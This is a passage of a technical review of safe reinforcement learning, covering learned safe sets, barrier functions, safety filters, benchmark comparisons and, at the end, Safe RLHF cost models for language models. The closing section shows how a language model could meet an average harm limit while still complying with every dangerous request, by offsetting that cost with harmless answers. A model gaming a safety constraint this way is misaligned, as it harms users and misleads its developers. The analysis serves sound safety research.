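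When a small change in the penalty makes the policy jump from over the budget to under it, the choice of method depends on whether the budget limits the average cost or the cost of every run. If it limits the average, the agent can pick one of the two policies at random for each episode, in the proportion that meets the budget. If every run has to comply, this mixture is unacceptable, and so is any method that limits only expected cost. A damped multiplier is then useful only if the cost hardly varies between runs.

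Whatever the method, the policy to test is the one that will be deployed. Testing several late checkpoints separately shows whether training has settled or is still switching between extremes. Removing a policy's randomness before deployment is harmless under a total ban if the most likely action is always safe, but it can be a serious mistake under a budget. With a budget of 35, the delivery robot's best policy takes the fast route on three trips out of four. Without the randomness, it takes the fast route every time and reaches 40, which is over the budget.

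## How well a learned level set marks the true safe set

Methods that confine an agent to a safe set, and filters that correct its actions, depend on an accurate boundary. A learned safe set can include false-safe states, from which failure is unavoidable, or exclude false-unsafe states, from which the agent could avoid failure. Excluding false-unsafe states makes the agent give up reward unnecessarily. For the car at 10 m/s, the true boundary is 10 metres from the wall, so a learned boundary at 9 metres creates false-safe states and one at 12 metres creates false-unsafe states.

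### Choosing a threshold for penalised values

A large enough penalty for failure makes every doomed state worth less than every safe one. Massiani and colleagues proved that any threshold between the two groups then recovers the safe set exactly:

highest V_p outside the safe set < threshold ≤ lowest V inside it.

In discrete time, this can require a larger penalty than the one that makes the policy safe. Raising the penalty widens the interval. For the shelf robot with a time constant of 1 and a penalty of 6, doomed states are worth at most −1.58 and safe states at least −0.99, so a threshold of −1.2 separates them. A threshold of zero is too high, because only states at the far end of the shelf have values that high.

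The interval of valid thresholds can be too narrow to use. When the satellite's reward penalises speed and thrust, a failure penalty of 136 makes the policy safe, but the valid thresholds run only from −4.54 to −4.53. A network would have to be accurate to about 0.005 in every state for any threshold to separate safe from unsafe states reliably. Increasing the failure penalty widens the interval slowly, since another 100 points lower the value of a state ten seconds from failure by only 0.6.

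A threshold of zero gives the satellite a smaller set than the true one. The satellite may be unable to stay in this smaller set, even though the set looks cautious. Suppose a state has a value of −0.4 and every available action has a reward of zero for the next second. The best next state then has a value of −0.4/0.6, or −0.67, because the future penalties are a second closer. With a threshold of −0.5, the satellite starts inside the level set and must leave it one step later, even though it is in no danger. A filter built on this set would have no permitted action.

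*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* tries to stop discounting from closing the gap between the values of safe and doomed states. The agent earns a small positive reward at every safe step, and its penalty for entering the failure set at step t is 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which cancels the discount. Safe states then have positive values and doomed states negative ones, so zero is the right threshold. But with γ = 0.99, the penalty is 273 at step 100 and about 15,000 at step 500, a wide range for one network to learn. The method therefore limits episode length, and the paper suggests raising the threshold when the learned values are inaccurate.

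Raising the threshold is safer with the exact safety value, which is the worst margin on the best trajectory. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* that the system can stay inside any of this value's level sets, not only the one at zero. If the worst margin still to come is 2 metres, following the best trajectory can't make the worst remaining margin any smaller. For the car, a threshold of 1 metre means stopping a metre short of the wall.

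*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of buffer with a robot arm that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The last state of each plan must have a safety value above a small positive number. If the safety value is exact and the arm starts in a safe state, a valid plan always exists, however short the planning horizon, because the arm can follow the rest of its previous plan and then continue from there in the safest way. The condition on the last state solves the problem with the short-sighted rule in the first section, which did not restrict where the look-ahead ended. When the safety value is learned, the buffer has to cover the network's errors.

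### When a value function is a barrier function

In discrete time, a control barrier function h must be negative in every failure state, and from every state with h ≥ 0, some action must keep h from falling by more than a fixed fraction α of its current value in one step. A function can have the correct boundary and still fail the second condition.

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, found a simple reward that produces such a function. The agent earns 1 for every safe step and 0 for the step into failure, which ends the episode. A safe state is worth 1/(1 − γ), because the agent can collect the reward forever. A state from which the agent can delay failure for at most k steps is worth about (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). If no doomed state can delay failure for more than H steps, the function V − R is a control barrier function for any threshold R with

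(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) < R ≤ 1/(1 − γ).

A learned value function also works if its error is below half the width of this interval in every state. With γ = 0.99, a safe state is worth 100, and the tolerance depends heavily on H:

| Longest delay before failure, H | Highest doomed value | Tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.6 | 45.2 |
| 100 steps | 63.4 | 18.3 |
| 500 steps | 99.3 | 0.3 |

Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive, which is true for their example of H = 10, but it is strict for systems that fail slowly. Errors also weaken the barrier. With an error of up to 10 points and a threshold of 50, the theorem requires an α of at least a third, so h may fall by a third in one step.

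The designer doesn't have to specify H, but the threshold sets it implicitly. Tan and colleagues used a threshold of R = 50 in their experiments. A state from which failure is unavoidable reaches that threshold if failure can be delayed for 69 steps, so any state that takes longer to fail counts as safe.

Tan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole on a cart. They measured validity, the share of sampled states that satisfy both barrier conditions, and coverage, the share that the level set includes. The plain network's policy scored 493 out of 500, but the network's validity was only 48%. When they used this network to filter random actions, the pole stayed up for about 9 steps. A network can therefore choose good actions in the states its policy visits and still be wrong about most of the surrounding states.

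Limiting the network's output to the possible range of values and training it directly on failure states raised validity to nearly 100%. The agent never visits most failure states because the episode ends at the edge of the failure region. More varied starting states increased coverage. Even the best network did not prevent every failure when it filtered random actions.

Massiani and colleagues have a similar result for penalised values. If the value function is smooth inside the safe set and not flat at the set's boundary, subtracting a valid threshold from it gives a barrier function. This may no longer hold if the threshold is above the valid interval, for the same reason that the satellite may have to leave its smaller set.

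### How discounting moves the boundary

The discounted update for the safety value mixes the present margin with the worst one to come, which is why a doomed car could look safe. Consider a state whose margin is 1 now and −0.01 at every later step, whatever the agent does. The state is doomed, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted safety value is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.01) = 0.091.

A threshold of zero marks the state as safe. At γ = 0.99, the value is still positive, at 0.0001, and it becomes negative only when γ exceeds about 0.9901. If the update is otherwise exact, discounting can create false-safe states but never false-unsafe ones, because adding some of the present margin can't make the result lower than the worst margin.

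The sign-preserving update of El-Hajj and colleagues gives −0.009 in this example. But if the same violation of 0.01 began 100 steps later, its discounted size would be less than 0.000001, far below the error of an ordinary network. A network trained on these values may therefore not find the boundary, even though it is exact in theory.

### Learning a sequence of shrinking sets

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid discounting by learning sets instead of values. Their method, MoViL, learns from recorded data. It starts with K₀, the set of all states outside the failure set, and then shrinks it:

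Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action leads back into Kₖ.

The set Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for k more steps. Computing these sets for increasing k is the same process that found the car's safe set on a grid, where each sweep added a second of look-ahead. Wang and Zhang proved that the sets shrink to exactly the true safe set if K₀ is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and small changes in state or action have small effects on the next state.

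For each set, a network learns to classify states. A recorded step gets the label 1 if it involved no violation and ended in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. Unlike discounted margins, these labels don't shrink as the horizon grows.

The safe set is hard to learn from recorded actions because a state belongs in it if a single action keeps it safe, even if most of the recorded actions were bad. MoViL gives successful steps 199 times the weight of unsuccessful ones, so that rare successes still affect what the network learns. A correction converts the network's output back into an estimate of how often the recorded actions succeeded. If 5% succeeded, the network outputs about 0.91, and the correction returns 0.05. MoViL keeps a state if the estimate is at least p_min, which Wang and Zhang set to 10%.

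Wrongly removing a state is worse here than wrongly keeping one, because a wrongly kept state can still be removed at a later stage. A removed state never returns, and its absence makes the states that lead to it look unsafe too. MoViL therefore keeps a state in the k-th set, whatever the network predicts, if a recorded trajectory continued from it for k steps without a violation.

A second theorem covers learning from data in systems without randomness. Suppose that from every state in some region, the recorded actions keep the system in that region with probability at least a. The learned set then includes the whole region and no doomed states, provided the network always overestimates this probability by less than p_min and underestimates it by at most a − p_min. If p_min is 10% and the network may underestimate by 5 percentage points, the recorded actions must keep the system in the region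 at least 15% of the time from every state there. MoViL may therefore discard a state where only full braking can save the car if the recorded drivers rarely braked fully.

### Two kinds of error on a simple car

Wang and Zhang tested the boundary on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed of 1 and can only steer. It must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. They computed the true safe set numerically on a grid of about 330,000 points and compared three learned versions with it on 60,000 test states. MoViL and FISOR, the offline method of Zheng and colleagues, learned from the same 200,000 recorded steps. FVI, the method of El-Hajj and colleagues, used the known dynamics.

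| Method | Overlap with the true set | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

Overlap is the number of states that both sets contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. MoViL's lead over FVI is about as large as the variation between its three training runs, so its clearer advantages are speed and the ability to learn without a model of the car.

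The overlap score also doesn't show which kinds of errors a method makes. FISOR has the lowest overlap but is the only method that makes no dangerous errors, while MoViL makes twice as many as FVI. The error rates in the table imply that only about one test state in ten was unsafe, so a method that marked every state as safe would score about 90%.

MoViL passed 99% overlap by its eighth set, which covers only the next 0.8 seconds. Most doomed states in this task evidently fail quickly, so the test doesn't show how well the method works over the long horizons Wang and Zhang designed it for.

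### Why FISOR was too cautious

Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's caution to its discounted values, for which zero is not exactly the right threshold. But discounting alone can't be the cause, because it makes the safe set too large. A more likely cause is the asymmetric regression that FISOR uses to estimate the value of the safest recorded action.

This estimate always lies between the safest action's value and the average value. Suppose a state near the boundary has two equally common recorded actions, with safety values of 0.5 and −6. The state is safe because the first action is safe. With FISOR's setting of 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.15, so the state counts as unsafe. The next update uses this estimate to evaluate the states that lead to this one, so the error can spread to earlier states. The underestimate is larger when the safe action is rarer. If an action with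 a value of 4 makes up a tenth of the data and the rest have a value of −6, the estimate is −1.

This explanation follows from the update rules, but Wang and Zhang's experiments don't separate the two effects. If the explanation is right, FISOR's caution depends on the data. Where most recorded actions are nearly as safe as the best one, the regression error is small, and discounting could push the boundary the other way.

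### Results on 17 offline tasks

MoViL trains two more networks to predict whether an action will keep the agent inside the learned set. A separate policy imitates recorded trajectories with low cost and high return. If either network scores the policy's action below 0.99, the agent compares ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. MoViL then acts as a safety filter, although the fallback action doesn't have to pass the same test.

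Wang and Zhang compared it with six other methods on eight simulated robot tasks and nine driving tasks. A cost of 1 in the table means the agent used its whole budget. LSPC and GSCO are recent methods that build safety into a compressed representation of actions, and CDT is a sequence model that takes a target return and cost as inputs.

| Method | Robots: return | Robots: cost | Driving: return | Driving: cost | Tasks within budget |
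|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 17 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 16 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 9 |
| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 6 |

On seven tasks, MoViL had the highest return of any method that stayed within the cost budget, and on two more it tied for the highest. On four driving tasks, LSPC had a higher return than MoViL and still met the budget, though its costs were much higher. MoViL's average cost was not zero, even though its formal objective is zero violations.

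The imitation policy explains part of this result. Without the filter, it earned the highest return on the robot tasks, but its average cost was close to the budget. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost gave a much lower return, and the cost was still higher than with the full method. Removing the correction to the network's output raised the cost, and removing the protection of recorded safe states raised it further and reduced the return.

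Training the safety networks on a quarter of the data made little difference on three tasks. Wang and Zhang read this as a sign that the method needs little data. It could also mean that an imitation policy trained on low-cost trajectories seldom goes near the boundary, so the boundary's exact position matters less on these tasks.

### Boundaries without a usable slope

A learned function can have the right zero level set and still be a poor basis for a filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that see through cameras. A safety margin for spilling the contents of a bag is hard to write down, but a person can label each image as a spill or not. A classifier trained on these labels gives nearly the same high score to every safe image, and the score drops sharply at the boundary. A safety value learned from this classifier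 is also almost flat across the safe set, so a filter can't distinguish a slightly risky action from a very safe one until the robot is almost at the boundary.

Nakamura and colleagues proved a limit on how steep the discounted safety value can be:

steepness of V_S ≤ steepness of the margin × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)}.

L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states under the same action, and the result requires γL < 1. With γ = 0.9 and L = 1.05, the safety value is at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin. The bound shows that a smooth margin is enough to give a smooth safety value. Nakamura and colleagues also conclude that a smooth margin is necessary. An upper bound can't establish that, but their experiments support it.

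The remedy needs no extra labels. It trains the margin to score safe images above failed ones, penalises slopes that differ from a chosen value on the lines between them, and adds a term to keep the margin's sign correct. The method also fills half of the safety critic's training data with trajectories from the task policy, because a critic trained only on cautious behaviour gives poor estimates for the actions the filter has to evaluate.

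In simulation, the largest jump in the margin between steps fell by 86%, with slightly better classification. On a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets, they ran 60 trials with each filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safest action | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
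| Barrier function, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, but they corrected the arm differently. The smooth version could guide it towards a safer grip, while the others mostly stopped it from lifting. Some trials still stalled because the corrections took the arm into situations its policy had not learned to handle.

### Repairing a nearly safe function

Tonkens and colleagues use a learned function as a first guess and correct it on a grid, if necessary while the robot is operating. Their basic method repeatedly applies the reachability update. If the calculation converges, the final level set contains only safe states, and the system can stay inside it. Before convergence, the level set can grow to include states from which failure is unavoidable.

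A more cautious version works in two phases. At first, updates may only lower the function, so the level set shrinks until the system can stay inside it. Updates may then raise the function again to recover safe states. Tonkens and colleagues proved that the set of states wrongly marked safe never grows during this process.

Suppose the learned function for the car is d − v²/12, which puts the boundary at 8.3 metres for a speed of 10 m/s. Even under full braking, this function falls as the car approaches the wall, so the first phase lowers it until the boundary reaches 10 metres. If the learned function is d − v²/8, the boundary is at 12.5 metres. The car can already stay inside that set, so the first phase does not change the function, and only the second can recover the missing safe states. A faster method, HJ-Patch, updates only the states near the boundary. It finds the largest set inside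 the original one that the system can stay in, so it removes false-safe states but cannot add false-unsafe ones.

Tonkens and colleagues used their methods on ground vehicles and quadcopters that met new obstacles and unexpected wind. The guarantee covers the boundary of the safe set, but it does not ensure that the robot is inside it. When an obstacle appears suddenly, the robot may already be in a state where failure is unavoidable, however the function is corrected. The methods also need a model of the dynamics and a grid, which limits them to systems with few dimensions and rules out the larger systems that most need a learned function.

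### What a check can prove

To certify a level set, a verifier must show that it contains no failure state and that every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside. If both conditions hold everywhere, the set has no false-safe states, but it may still leave out much of the true safe set. Even the empty set passes the check, which is why Tan and colleagues report coverage alongside validity. In their experiments, coverage tended to fall as validity rose.

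Testing random states gives weaker evidence. If 5,000 states all pass, the failure rate is below 0.06% with 95% confidence. But any failures may all lie along the boundary, where an agent pursuing reward spends much of its time. If an agent made 100 independent decisions near the boundary in each run, each with a 0.42% chance of relying on a false-safe state, about a third of runs would include at least one such mistake.

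Tan and colleagues accept that their validity score is a statistical argument and that proof is impossible when the dynamics are a complete black box. With a partly known model, a verifier can check the conditions at every point of a fine grid. If they hold by a large enough margin, limits on how fast the functions change guarantee that they also hold between the points. Steeper functions need finer grids, so the smooth margins of Nakamura and colleagues might also make verification easier. The number of points still severely limits this method, since 100 points along each of six dimensions makes a trillion. Tan and colleagues leave formal verification of high-dimensional robots as an open problem.

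A proof also holds only for the dynamics model it uses. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² in the model, a verifier can certify that it is safe at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres from the wall. If rain reduces the actual braking to 4 m/s², the true boundary at that speed moves to 12.5 metres, and the certified set contains states from which the car will hit the wall.

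## Return and violations when the methods are compared

A safety method can reduce the agent's return, allow violations while the agent is learning, and leave violations in the finished policy. How much each of these matters depends on where training takes place. A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, but a crash on a real robot does as much damage during training as afterward.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated navigation tasks with a standard way of measuring all three. Its developers compared Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) with adaptive multipliers added to PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms for training a policy. Each method had a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over 18 tasks, as percentages of the figures for a PPO agent with no constraint:

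| Method | Return | Cost above the budget after training | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The multiplier methods came close to the budget and CPO did not, which reversed the earlier finding of Achiam and colleagues. Bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation, since Achiam also worked on the benchmark. But the multiplier methods lost most of the return. With a four-legged robot, their return was at most 5% of the unconstrained agent's. CPO's was 55%, but it exceeded the budget by slightly more than the unconstrained agent did.

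The ranking changed again on a later benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). Second-order methods, which include CPO, earned similar rewards with fewer violations on navigation tasks, but earned lower rewards on tasks with a speed limit.

### Violations during training

Oh and colleagues, who proved that a perfect filter doesn't lower the best achievable return, tested imperfect filters on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, a two-wheel-drive car had to reach a target inside a walled square with four pillars. In Circle, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. Hitting a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation and ended the episode. They trained each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle:

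- With a rollout filter, the car had no violations on either task.
- With a filter based on a learned safety value, it had some violations because of errors in the network, but fewer than with either method below.
- With no filter, and only the end of the episode as a deterrent, it had the second most violations on Goal and the most on Circle.
- With CPO, it had the most on Goal and the second most on Circle.

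The rollout filter's record of no violations depends on an accurate simulator and a state known to be safe, which many robots lack. For this car, the safe state is a standstill. A car can stop almost anywhere, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and a walking robot may fall if it stops mid-stride.

The count also leaves out the filter's training. Oh and colleagues first trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget for Goal. That policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, so it presumably crashed many times. This training is easier to justify if the same filter is then used for many tasks.

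Without a filter, an agent has to learn what is dangerous while it pursues the task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in Reachability Constrained RL, their method for confining the task to a learned safe set. They write that the method aims for safety after training converges. Early in training, they report, it leads to more violations because the agent explores the boundary of the safe set instead of staying well inside. Using the whole safe set helps the agent earn more reward, but it is risky while the learned boundary is still wrong.

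Multiplier methods suffer instead from the lag described earlier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute violations during training to the multiplier's oscillation and overshoot. Their PID rule achieved the best result on Safety Gym at the time.

### Violations after training

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH, their learned filter, with four other methods on a task in which a point accelerates along a line. The point must stay within one unit of the centre, but its reward is highest two units away, so seeking reward conflicts directly with staying safe. They trained each method three times and tested it from 4,096 starting states, including 350 from which a violation was unavoidable.

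From the safe starts, FAITH had no violations and the highest return of any method that stayed safe. Its return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the calculated optimum. The alternatives fell short in different ways:

- A fixed penalty traded return against safety, depending on its weight.
- Reachability Constrained RL, a primal-dual (multiplier) method, gave very different results from one run to the next.
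- A primal method, which has no multiplier and alternates between increasing return and reducing violations, let the point cross the boundary.
- A barrier filter gave poor trajectories because its simplified model ignored the limit on acceleration.

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents through the barrier filter. At a cautious setting, 99.95% of trajectories were safe and the return was −241.4. At a less cautious setting, the return rose to −187.5, higher than the safe optimum, but every trajectory left the permitted range. From starts where a violation was unavoidable, a penalty with a weight of 100 limited the overshoot as effectively as FAITH. On a Safety Gym version of Circle, FAITH again had no violations, while every other method had some.

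Yun and colleagues ran a larger comparison with a common safety goal. One task was to keep a vehicle in its lane, and the other was to fly a quadrotor through a vertical loop under a 3-metre ceiling. In both, the path the agent had to follow deliberately left the safe set. They trained each method ten times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes. The multiplier method and CPO had a cost limit of zero. The errors below measure the distance from the intended path in metres:

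| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
| Adaptive multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| Barrier filter and safety reward | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Rollout filter added after training | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
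| Yun and colleagues' filter | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The large penalty was almost as safe as the filters, and its worst violation of the ceiling was 4 millimetres. This fits the earlier theory for cases where no failure is allowed. The adaptive multiplier should also have stopped the violations, but it did not reliably do so within the training time. On the loop, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier's typical safety rate was 19% to 100%.

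### Removing the filter after training

A filter takes up computing time on the robot and may respond badly to noisy sensors, so engineers would like to train with it and then remove it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested this on a simulated agent that had to cross a field of obstacles. During training, a barrier filter corrected the agent's velocity, and an extra reward term penalised proposals that broke the barrier condition or needed a large correction. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the agent reached its goal without a collision:

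| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with the filter alone did worse than an agent trained without one. It had learned to rely on the corrections, as expected from the earlier account of action aliasing. Adding the safety reward prevented most of this drop in performance, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

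The safety reward alone did almost as well as the combination, and the gap of 0.8 percentage points over 1,000 environments could be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when Yang and colleagues added noise to the agent's motion in training. When tested without a filter, the combined method then succeeded 91.7% of the time and the reward alone 87.6%. The filter also prevented violations during training and made the agent learn faster. Violations are easy to avoid in this task, though, because the agent sets its velocity directly and can stop at once. Apart from the effects of noise, there are no states from which a violation is unavoidable.

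Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre steps, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the safety additions. These trials show that the method can work on hardware, but Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for them.

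Yun and colleagues found a much larger effect on their quadrotor. Every episode was safe with the filter, and none was safe when they removed it after training. The intended path went through the ceiling and the reward included no safety term, so training did not teach the policy to avoid that path.

### What safety costs in return

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, filtering did not reduce return. On Goal, both filtered agents finished with the same return as the unfiltered one. CPO was far behind after 100,000 steps but caught up when trained to convergence.

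On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned fastest and had the highest return. CPO's return was still almost zero at 150,000 steps, and after convergence it only matched the returns of the unfiltered agent and the agent with the value filter. The filtering theorem doesn't explain why the agent with the rollout filter did better than the unfiltered agent, which can choose any policy that a filtered one can. The unfiltered agent must therefore have settled on a worse policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter speeds up learning by preventing attempts that would end at the wall. Fast driving makes such attempts common on Circle, whereas on Goal the shortest route is often clear.

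The humanoid results of Zhang and colleagues give a more detailed picture of the trade-off. A simulated robot with 29 joints had to follow a walking command while keeping its whole body out of protected regions that stood for people. In a second task, the robot also received a push at the start. The barrier filter has a setting, its gain, that determines how quickly the robot may approach a region:

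| Controller | Walking: safe | Walking: return | Pushed: safe | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

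For walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return, while the barrier filter kept 86% to 90% at the same level of safety. With a gain of 1, the barrier filter also kept 97%, but about 12 of 4,096 trajectories were unsafe instead of 2. FAITH's main advantage is therefore that it removes the last few violations.

After a push, FAITH was the safest method by less than one percentage point, but its return was about 30% lower than the barrier filter's. The return was lower because of the deliberate falls described earlier, since a robot on the ground earns little task reward. Whether the small gain in safety justifies the lower return depends on what the robot might fall on.

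Whether the agent trained with its filter on had a large effect on return. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter and added it afterwards, the return on the Safety Gym task fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Yun and colleagues found tracking errors 41% to 45% higher when they did the same with the quadrotor.

The other was the quality of the fallback policy. When Yun and colleagues replaced their learned fallback with a hand-designed one, the lane error rose from 0.53 to 0.97 metres and the loop error from 0.59 to 1.34, though every episode was still safe. The barrier filter did even worse on the loop, partly because its safety condition could adjust the quadrotor's thrust but not its rotation.

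### How fair the comparisons are

Researchers introducing their own method ran most of these experiments, and they also chose how to run the methods they compared it with. Oh and colleagues used CPO as released, with 64 units in each layer of its policy network, while the other methods had 256. They also used 100,000 steps, 1% of the number the Safety Gym developers used for CPO on a similar car. For the value-based filter, by contrast, they tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations.

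On the two smaller tasks, Zhang and colleagues selected the safest of three late checkpoints for every method, which is fair. On the humanoid, they left out the penalty, primal-dual and primal methods because of "poor performance", without giving figures. The 97% result is therefore a comparison only with barrier filters and with no filter. The spreads they report for the humanoid measure variation between episodes, not between training runs.

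Yun and colleagues gave every method the same tasks, rewards and starting states. They also reused their own method's training settings for the other methods wherever possible, which may suit some methods better than others. The researchers searched over a dozen combinations of settings for the barrier filter but tried only two penalties, 1 and 1,000. A penalty between these might have kept the vehicle in its lane with less than 1.11 metres of error.

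A method's results also tend to be better in the paper that introduced it than in later papers. Yu and colleagues reported that Reachability Constrained RL followed a quadrotor's path accurately with no violations once trained, while a multiplier and a fixed penalty both got higher return by breaking the altitude limits. Zhang and colleagues found the same method unstable on a task with a point moving along a line. CPO's results follow a similar pattern. Differences between tasks may explain part of this, but experience with a method's settings probably matters too.

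The methods also often had different safety goals. In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, the filters were designed to prevent every violation, CPO limited the expected cost, and the unfiltered agent had no explicit safety goal. The number of violations shows which agent was safest, but it is a poor measure of how well CPO solved its own problem. Yun and colleagues made a fairer comparison by setting the limit to zero, but the filters still used a known model of the vehicle's motion, which the other methods lacked.

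Most of these experiments used few tasks. Oh and colleagues used one robot on two tasks with fixed walls and pillars, Zhang and colleagues used four tasks, and Yun and colleagues used two in their main comparison. Yang and colleagues give success rates for only one task. The Safety Gym comparison covered 18 tasks but included no filters. None of these experiments tested a method that ranks safety above the task.

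Evidence is thin even for multiplier methods, the most common approach. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have published little on the best trade-off between return and cost that these methods can reach. Without that reference point, a poor result could mean either that the approach is limited or that training settled on the wrong multiplier.

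## Constraining language models with a learned harm score

A robot's designer can usually define the failure set, because sensors can detect a collision or a fall. No comparable test exists for whether a paragraph would help someone commit fraud, so language model developers ask people to judge answers and train a network to predict those judgements. The network's output then serves as the cost signal.

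Other parts of the problem are simpler than in robotics. Most of this work treats the prompt as the state and the complete answer as a single action, after which the episode ends. The cost value of a prompt is then the expected cost of answering it. The model can also refuse, so hardly any prompt puts it in a doomed state. Finding the boundary of a safe set therefore matters less than measuring harm, and researchers have mostly borrowed the constrained approach.

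### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. However, a single comparison combines judgments about helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but also more harmful than a refusal.

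In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first labelled each answer, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for each criterion. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

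The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that A is the more harmful one is

1/(1 + exp(C(B) − C(A))).

If two answers' harm scores differ by 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is the more harmful one. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, because only the difference matters. A cost limit, however, requires a fixed zero point. The safety labels provide it through extra terms in the training objective, which push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

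Ideally, Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They judged this too hard to guarantee for all possible answers, so they limited the average instead:

expected C + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. An adaptive multiplier enforces it.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small assistant model, over three rounds of data collection and training. The second and third rounds included prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that annotators considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. At those differences, judges would be expected to prefer the final model's answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

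Each round brought new data as well as more training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the constraint. A more direct test replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The two smallest and three largest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better but produced smaller improvements than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

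### Harmless answers can offset severe ones

In the robot tasks, cost was never negative, so a safe step added nothing to the total. In Safe RLHF, safe answers have a negative cost, which can offset the cost of harmful ones. Suppose every answer to an ordinary prompt has a cost of −2. Suppose also that the model complies with every dangerous request, at a cost of 10 each time. With a limit of zero, the outcome depends on the mix of prompts:

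| Share of dangerous prompts | Average cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.4 | Yes |
| 10% | −0.8 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.4 | No |

In the first two rows, the model passes without ever refusing a dangerous request. A developer can accidentally loosen the constraint by adding ordinary prompts to the training data. A limit of −1.5 would reject the model in the first row, but that model could meet the limit without changing any of its dangerous answers. It would only have to lower the harm score of its ordinary answers from −2 to −2.2.

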